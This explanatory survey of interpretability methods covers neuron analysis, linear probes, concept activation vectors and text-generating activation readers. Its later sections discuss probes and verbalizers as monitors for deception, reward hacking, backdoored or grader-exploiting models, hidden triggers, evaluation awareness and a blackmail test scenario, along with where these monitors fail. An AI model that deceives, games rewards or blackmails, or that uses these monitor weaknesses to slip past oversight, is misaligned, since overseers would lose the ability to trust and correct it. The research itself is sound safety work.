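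In language models, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These shares depend on how strong an activation must be to count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it could be said to have one job or several. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the figures as a rough guide.

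Unlike the participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments, the people who judged these neurons knew the hypothesis. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran blind tests on nine image networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. None of the modern networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. They didn't test Cammarata's retrained versions, so the two findings may be compatible, but together the findings are a good reason to run a blind test on those versions.

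### Testing neurons in one language model

A technical paper followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons. Its neurons are more complicated than a ReLU. Each computes two weighted sums of its inputs, called the gate and the up value, and combines them:

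activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the gate is 3 and the up value is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the up value is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, so these neurons have two poles. If the gate is −3 and the up value is 2, the activation is only about −0.3, so a negative gate nearly shuts the neuron off. The neuron then multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that all layers read from and add to.

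Tigges and colleagues first tested how many activations the model needs. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.0, the model gave the correct next token about 6% less probability on average. A neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This supports Cammarata's decision to focus on strong activations.

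They then traced which earlier neurons caused a given activation and which later neurons used it, and grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Unlike the older way of counting, this one puts two texts about different subjects in the same mode if the network processes them alike. Some neurons remained polysemantic.

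AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. According to its description, one neuron fires on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the text is about wealth inequality. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways.

- A model that had only the description judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
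- The model predicted the neuron's activation token by token. After the researchers had removed the neuron, putting these predictions in its place undid 73% of the damage that could be undone, in the range of strong activations.
- Using the descriptions, a model wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is limited evidence, because random text seldom mentions the wealth of the 1% and a vague description such as "economic inequality" would also do well. The 73% is better evidence, because it measures the effect on the model's output and requires the description to supply the right activation at the right token.

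### Objections

The sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, "dense" models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons needed still rose, because larger models have so many more of them.

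| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's figure also leaves out the "shared expert", a group of neurons that the model uses for every token. With those neurons included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because of the router, the component that sorts tokens among the experts. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering program instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run that check on the model Goodfire used, whose router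 depends less on what the token is.

Even if a model uses 286,000 neurons for a token, each neuron could have a clear meaning. But nobody can read that many descriptions to understand one token, so the model's full computation would still be hard to follow.

Another objection concerns the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire's results depend on, since people most want interpretability for situations they didn't foresee. The post suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. A description that works on ordinary web pages might fail on all of these.

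Other researchers accept both readable neurons and superposition. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need to compress is much greater, but not in the neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, the superposition that Elhage and colleagues described is real, but researchers looked for it in the wrong part of the network.

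Researchers disagree most sharply about how much a readable neuron explains. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because researchers can know that one neuron responds to Colorado and another to tornadoes without knowing how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Cammarata acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

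### Reading a neuron by what it adds

Two posts from Anthropic's fellows programme study neurons through their outputs. In one of them, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at the output vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream, as well as at the inputs that activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". The neuron looks polysemantic if only its inputs are considered, and an automated description based on the texts that activate it doesn't mention the name.

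A neuron with two meanings causes trouble mainly if it adds both at once, which Shone and Dunlap found in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Facts were spread across neurons, as earlier researchers had thought. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

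In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether such neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons by their top passages, their descriptions and what they add to the output, without any training or labelled examples. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering (adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour), the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

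So a team with good labels should probably still train a detector. Neurons are more useful when nobody knows yet what to label. Shone and Dunlap studied fine-tuned models that researchers had trained to have backdoors or other hidden behaviours. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find the behaviours. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the changes in the neurons helped to show how.

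## Linear probes and concept directions

A property that no single neuron tracks may still be easy to detect from the activations of a whole layer. If researchers have examples with and without the property, they can train a probe, a small classifier that takes those activations as input. A linear probe assigns one weight to each neuron, and together the weights form a direction in the space of activations. Researchers use such directions to detect a property, to test whether the network relies on it, and to change the network's behavior.

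### Training a probe

1. Run the network on a set of inputs and store one layer's activations, h, for each.
2. Label each input, for example with 1 if a photograph shows an animal and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the activations.
4. Measure its accuracy on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

Training a linear probe doesn't change the network. Alain and Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained probes at successive depths of ResNet-50 to sort ImageNet photographs into the same 1,000 classes the network uses.

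| Where the probe reads | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Input pixels | 99% |
| After block 1 | 94% |
| After block 7 | 76% |
| After block 13 | 51% |
| After block 16, the last | 31% |

The error falls almost steadily because the share of the information that a linear classifier can use increases. No layer can add information about the photograph, since each layer computes its values from the one before. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the bytes in the image file. The printout contains everything the photograph does, but a person couldn't interpret it in time to be warned of the lion.

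A layer can make a probe more accurate even if the network hasn't been trained. On handwritten digits, passing the images through a network with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. For a fair test, researchers therefore need to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and report both results.

A probe on a wide layer can also have enough weights to memorise its training examples. The first layers of Inception v3, for example, produce a few million activations per image. To reduce the number of weights, Alain and Bengio gave the probe a random subset of the activations or averaged each channel over the image.

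### What a high accuracy means

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first, h₁, responds to fur, and the second, h₂, is 1 for outdoor photographs and 0 for indoor ones. If the logit for "dog" is 3h₁, a probe can separate outdoor photographs from indoor ones perfectly, but changing h₂ has no effect on the logit. The probe's accuracy shows that the information is available at that layer, not that any later layer uses it.

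A probe's accuracy sometimes shows little about the layer, because a powerful probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how far this happens in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify which of 45 parts of speech each word in a sentence was. For comparison, they made a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. "Dog", for example, might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

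| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gains a tenth of a point on the real tags, and the middle column suggests that memorising could explain the gain. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this size scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Small hidden layers reliably helped to restrain probes, but dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training and was the most popular method, did not.

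Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 versus 31.4). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only reflect that the word itself is easier to identify from that layer.

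*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind control tasks that random tags can't be in the representations, so any success in predicting them must come from the probe. Its own probe is a trained prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier. This probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Accuracy on random tags also depends on the representations, because a probe must recognise a word to memorise its tag, and some representations make that much easier than others. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the layer, and a low value casts doubt on a probe's result without disproving it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly says that when selectivity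 is low, one can't tell whether the probe has exploited irrelevant features.

The control also has to test for the shortcut that a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when researchers patch it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state is. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which tests for this shortcut in a way that random tags for each word would not. The real probes outperformed the control probes in all 50 cases, with an AUC higher by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

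### Deleting a direction

To find out whether a network uses what a probe can read, researchers delete it and watch the output. If u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the new activations are

h′ = h − (h·u)u.

For h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), h·u is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6). The probe's weighted sum is now zero for every input, so the probe always gives the same answer. A newly trained probe may still detect the property along another direction. The usual procedure is therefore to train a new probe, delete its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing.

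Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues called this amnesic probing in 2020 and applied it to the language model BERT. A probe's accuracy on a property did not indicate how much BERT's word predictions worsened when that property was removed. This result is the strongest reason not to treat probe accuracy as a measure of a property's importance.

The results of deletion can be ambiguous. If the output doesn't change, the network may not use the property, may hold a second copy that linear probes don't detect, or may recompute the property in a later layer from other information. If the output does change, the cause may be something else encoded in the deleted directions. Deleting 20 directions from a layer does some damage whatever they represent, so the effect should be compared with that of deleting 20 random directions. This comparison still doesn't separate properties that occur together in the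 data. If nearly all the plural nouns in the training sentences are also subjects, the direction a probe finds for "plural" will also partly encode "subject".

### Logistic regression against the difference of means

A linear probe is a linear model of the activations, so it can give weight to suppressors, as any linear model can. The two sensors from the section on coefficients can serve as an example if they are treated as neurons. The first neuron's activation is s + d and the second's is d, where s is 1 in class A and −1 in class B, and the disturbance d is 4 or −4 in both. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1). The simplest alternative is to subtract the average activations of class B from those of class A, which gives (2, 0).

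| | Logistic regression, (1, −1) | Difference of means, (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases classified correctly, with a cut-off at zero | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Class B case (3, 4) after adding the direction | (4, 3) | (5, 4) |
| Class B case (3, 4) after deleting the direction | (3.5, 3.5) | (0, 4) |

Logistic regression is clearly better for reading the class, because it subtracts the disturbance, but the difference of means is better for steering the network. Adding the difference of means turns (3, 4) into (5, 4), exactly what the network produces for class A with the same disturbance. Adding the logistic regression direction, (1, −1), also flips the probe's prediction, but it gives (4, 3), which the network never produces, and any later layer that reads the second neuron receives a different disturbance.

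The difference of means, (2, 0), is also the better direction to delete, because deleting it leaves only the disturbance. Deleting (1, −1) instead leaves both neurons at s/2 + d, which still averages 0.5 in class A and −0.5 in class B, so a new probe can recover some of the class information.

For two Gaussian classes with equal covariances, the best probe's direction matches the difference of means if the noise is equally large for every neuron and uncorrelated between neurons, which is rarely true of real activations. The difference of means also includes everything that differs between the two sets of examples, a weakness this small example doesn't show. If the dishonest answers in a dataset are also longer, the vector will include length. Logistic regression can pick up length too, so the better remedy is to use pairs of examples that differ in only one respect.

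### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, combined a probe with a gradient to measure how much a concept matters to a class. A user defines the concept with examples, which for stripes might be 30 pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. Its weight vector v, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector (CAV).

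The next step takes a picture x of the class in question, say a zebra, and finds how the zebra logit changes as the activations move slightly along v. This directional derivative is the gradient of the logit with respect to the layer's activations, multiplied by v:

S(x) = ∇logit · v

If the gradient is (3, −1) and v is (0.8, 0.6), S is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, so adding a little of the "stripes" direction raises the zebra logit. The TCAV (testing with CAVs) score is the fraction of the class's pictures for which S is positive. If four zebra pictures have derivatives of 1.8, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.9, the score is 0.75. According to *α-TCAV* (2026), values near 1 point to a mostly positive influence, values near 0 to a mostly negative one, and 0.5 is neutral. The size of the derivatives doesn't affect the score, so a hundred pictures with derivatives of 0.001 would give a score of 1.

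In two widely used image classifiers, the method linked red to fire engines, stripes to zebras, and Siberian huskies to dogsleds. Kim and colleagues checked what their vectors represented by sorting other pictures along them. When they sorted pictures of stripes along a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, which probably resemble what the people in the CEO pictures wore.

#### Testing against chance

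Any two sets of pictures, even two random ones, produce a vector. If all zebra pictures have similar gradients, nearly every random vector will also score close to 0 or 1, because the gradients all fall on the same side of it. A single high score is therefore very weak evidence that the concept matters to the network. Kim and colleagues retrain the vector many times, typically 500, with new random pictures each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5.

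*Explaining Explainability* (2024) compares the concept's scores with those of vectors trained on pairs of random sets, using 30 vectors per concept. The random vectors' average score is often very close to 0.5 but can differ, so it is safer to measure it than to assume 0.5.

The test is fairly easy to pass. With 500 runs whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5. Every run also uses the same striped pictures, so if most of them show animals on grass, all 500 vectors will partly encode grass and the result will still be stable.

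#### Entangled concepts and different layers

Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair in Kim and colleagues' example, tend to have similar vectors. Suppose the unit vector for grass is (1, 0) and the one for stripes is (0.8, 0.6), and the logit depends only on grass, with a gradient of (2, 0). The derivative along the stripes vector is 1.6 for every picture, so stripes get a score of 1 even though the part of their vector perpendicular to grass has no effect. Relative CAVs help with concepts of the same kind. To study stripes, the user trains the classifier on striped pictures against dotted and meshed ones, which removes what the three textures share from the vector. The score then describes stripes relative to dots and meshes, so it depends on which textures the user compares them with.

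A CAV is also specific to one layer. Suppose an early layer has no simple direction for stripes. The classifier there may separate the pictures by contrast, while a classifier in a late layer uses the stripes themselves. Scores of 0.5 and 0.95 from the two layers would then both be correct for their own vectors. An analyst who reports only the layer with the clearest result hides this difference, and testing twenty layers makes it more likely that at least one will show a clear result by chance.

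#### Suppressors in the vector

With the two neurons above, a classifier's direction can give a misleading score. Suppose the logit is h₁ + 2h₂. Along the difference of means, scaled to (1, 0), the derivative is 1, so the score is 1. Along the logistic regression direction, scaled to (0.71, −0.71), the derivative is 0.71 − 1.41 = −0.71, so the score is 0. The two directions give opposite scores for the same network and concept, and both scores would pass the test against chance.

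*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found this in experiments with two-dimensional data and with FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds in which researchers control which parts determine the class. The TCAV score should have been about 0.5 where the network was insensitive to the concept, but vectors from the usual classifier, a support vector machine, could give arbitrary scores. The paper's alternative, which follows the activation pattern instead of the weights, located the concept correctly in the image and gave its influence the correct sign, while the classifier's vectors produced noisy maps. An analyst can compute a difference of means in a second, so there is little reason to run TCAV with classifier weights alone.

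### Probes as monitors of language models

Interest in probes grew as hopes of explaining whole networks faded. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. Earlier that year, it had reported that ordinary linear probes recognised harmful requests almost perfectly, even in datasets unlike their training data. Probes restricted to a few features of a sparse autoencoder generalised less well to such datasets.

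*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes a similar shift by Anthropic's interpretability team, from trying to fully explain networks to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people mostly monitor language models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, and both are becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads activations doesn't depend on what the model writes.

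The best-known figures on detecting deception with probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a study of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained probes on simple material, such as answers the model gave when told to be honest or to lie, and tested them in more realistic settings, including one where the model hides insider trading. AUCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this performance too weak for a robust defence.

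The false alarms are one reason. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million responses, the probe would catch about 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real. The probe could still be useful as a first filter, since a slower and more expensive check would then have to examine only 1% of the responses, but it would be useless as grounds for blocking responses automatically.

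The other difficulty is transfer. A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, and instructed lies may differ from unprompted ones in many ways. Even a difference in length can matter. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes for detecting misuse generalized poorly from short inputs to long ones, and proposes new kinds of probe to address this. Testing on held-out examples from the same dataset would not reveal such a problem.

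More recent probes have been built to detect reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task by cheating. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating, and probes that detect it in real time. A probe alone can't show that a model knows it is cheating, as the title claims. The signal could instead represent that an answer key is in view, which would separate cheating runs from honest ones just as well. Distinguishing the two explanations would require runs in which the key is visible but the model does the task honestly. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

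### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only the concept its labels define. When auditors don't yet know which concept to look for, they can use tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey reports that this translation is proving tractable, and that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

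One of these tools, the Jacobian lens, is still linear. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use it to list the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point, whether or not it does. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, and the lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts. Because the slopes at some positions are very noisy, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, compute a separate average for each cluster of similar activations and learn how much weight to give each cluster, mostly discarding the noisy ones. They also replace the ordinary backward pass with layer-wise relevance propagation. The result is still a single linear map per layer, but it reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Ayonrinde and Lindsey present these results as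 preliminary.

#### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, obtain whole paragraphs. Their method uses two further language models, both made from copies of the one under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor gets close:

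share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The copies can't do the task initially, so the researchers first train them on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the score to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

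The training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects the output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, the usual rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common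 endings, though the steering worked only about half the time.

The descriptions have been most useful as a source of hypotheses. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. It is hard to see which labels they could have trained a probe on to reach the same hypothesis.

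Another use is to find signs that a model is treating a conversation as a test when it doesn't mention one in its written reasoning. The researchers read descriptions at 50 random points of each response and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 test suites, and on seven of those ten the model never raised the possibility in its written reasoning. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. As a further check, they steered the model using the difference in activations between a prompt that announced a test and a matched prompt that didn't. Adding this difference raised the number of flags on all six test suites they tried, and subtracting it lowered the number.

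These rates are useful only for comparing conditions, because reading 100 points instead of 50 would raise them. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the method found fewer signs of awareness than appeared in the written reasoning, because 50 points out of several thousand mostly missed the relevant passage.

#### What the descriptions get wrong

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has just read, and the rate stays about the same throughout training. For example, the description of a passage on Korean history referred to a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Statements about the general theme are right more often than names and quotations, and statements that recur at neighbouring tokens are right more often than those that appear once. Nobody has shown that these rules of thumb also apply to claims about what the model is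 inferring, which researchers can't check against the text.

The verbalizer is also a large network, so it may draw conclusions that go beyond what the activation contains, and there is no way to tell which part of the activation led to a given sentence. A probe only computes a weighted sum, which makes it much less able to add information that isn't there. But the verbalizer may be able to read information that a linear probe would miss because it isn't stored along a direction. Some information may be hard to recover through either verbalization or the model's own reports. The researchers mention hidden triggers planted in a model as a possible example.

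The choice of layer matters as much as it does for CAVs. In one audit, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit its grader's known biases and to hide that it did so. With a version of the tool that read a layer just before the middle of the network, the agents could find the root cause without seeing any of the training data. The output of versions that read a layer two-thirds of the way through included references to specific habits, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but not to the grader.

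The method's compute requirements limit where it can be used. Training a pair of models for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Each description then takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token of a text becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. A probe on a layer with 5,000 activations needs only 5,000 multiplications per token, which is negligible next to the computation needed to run the model. Probes can therefore run on all of a model's traffic, while the text tools have to be reserved for passages someone has a reason to examine.
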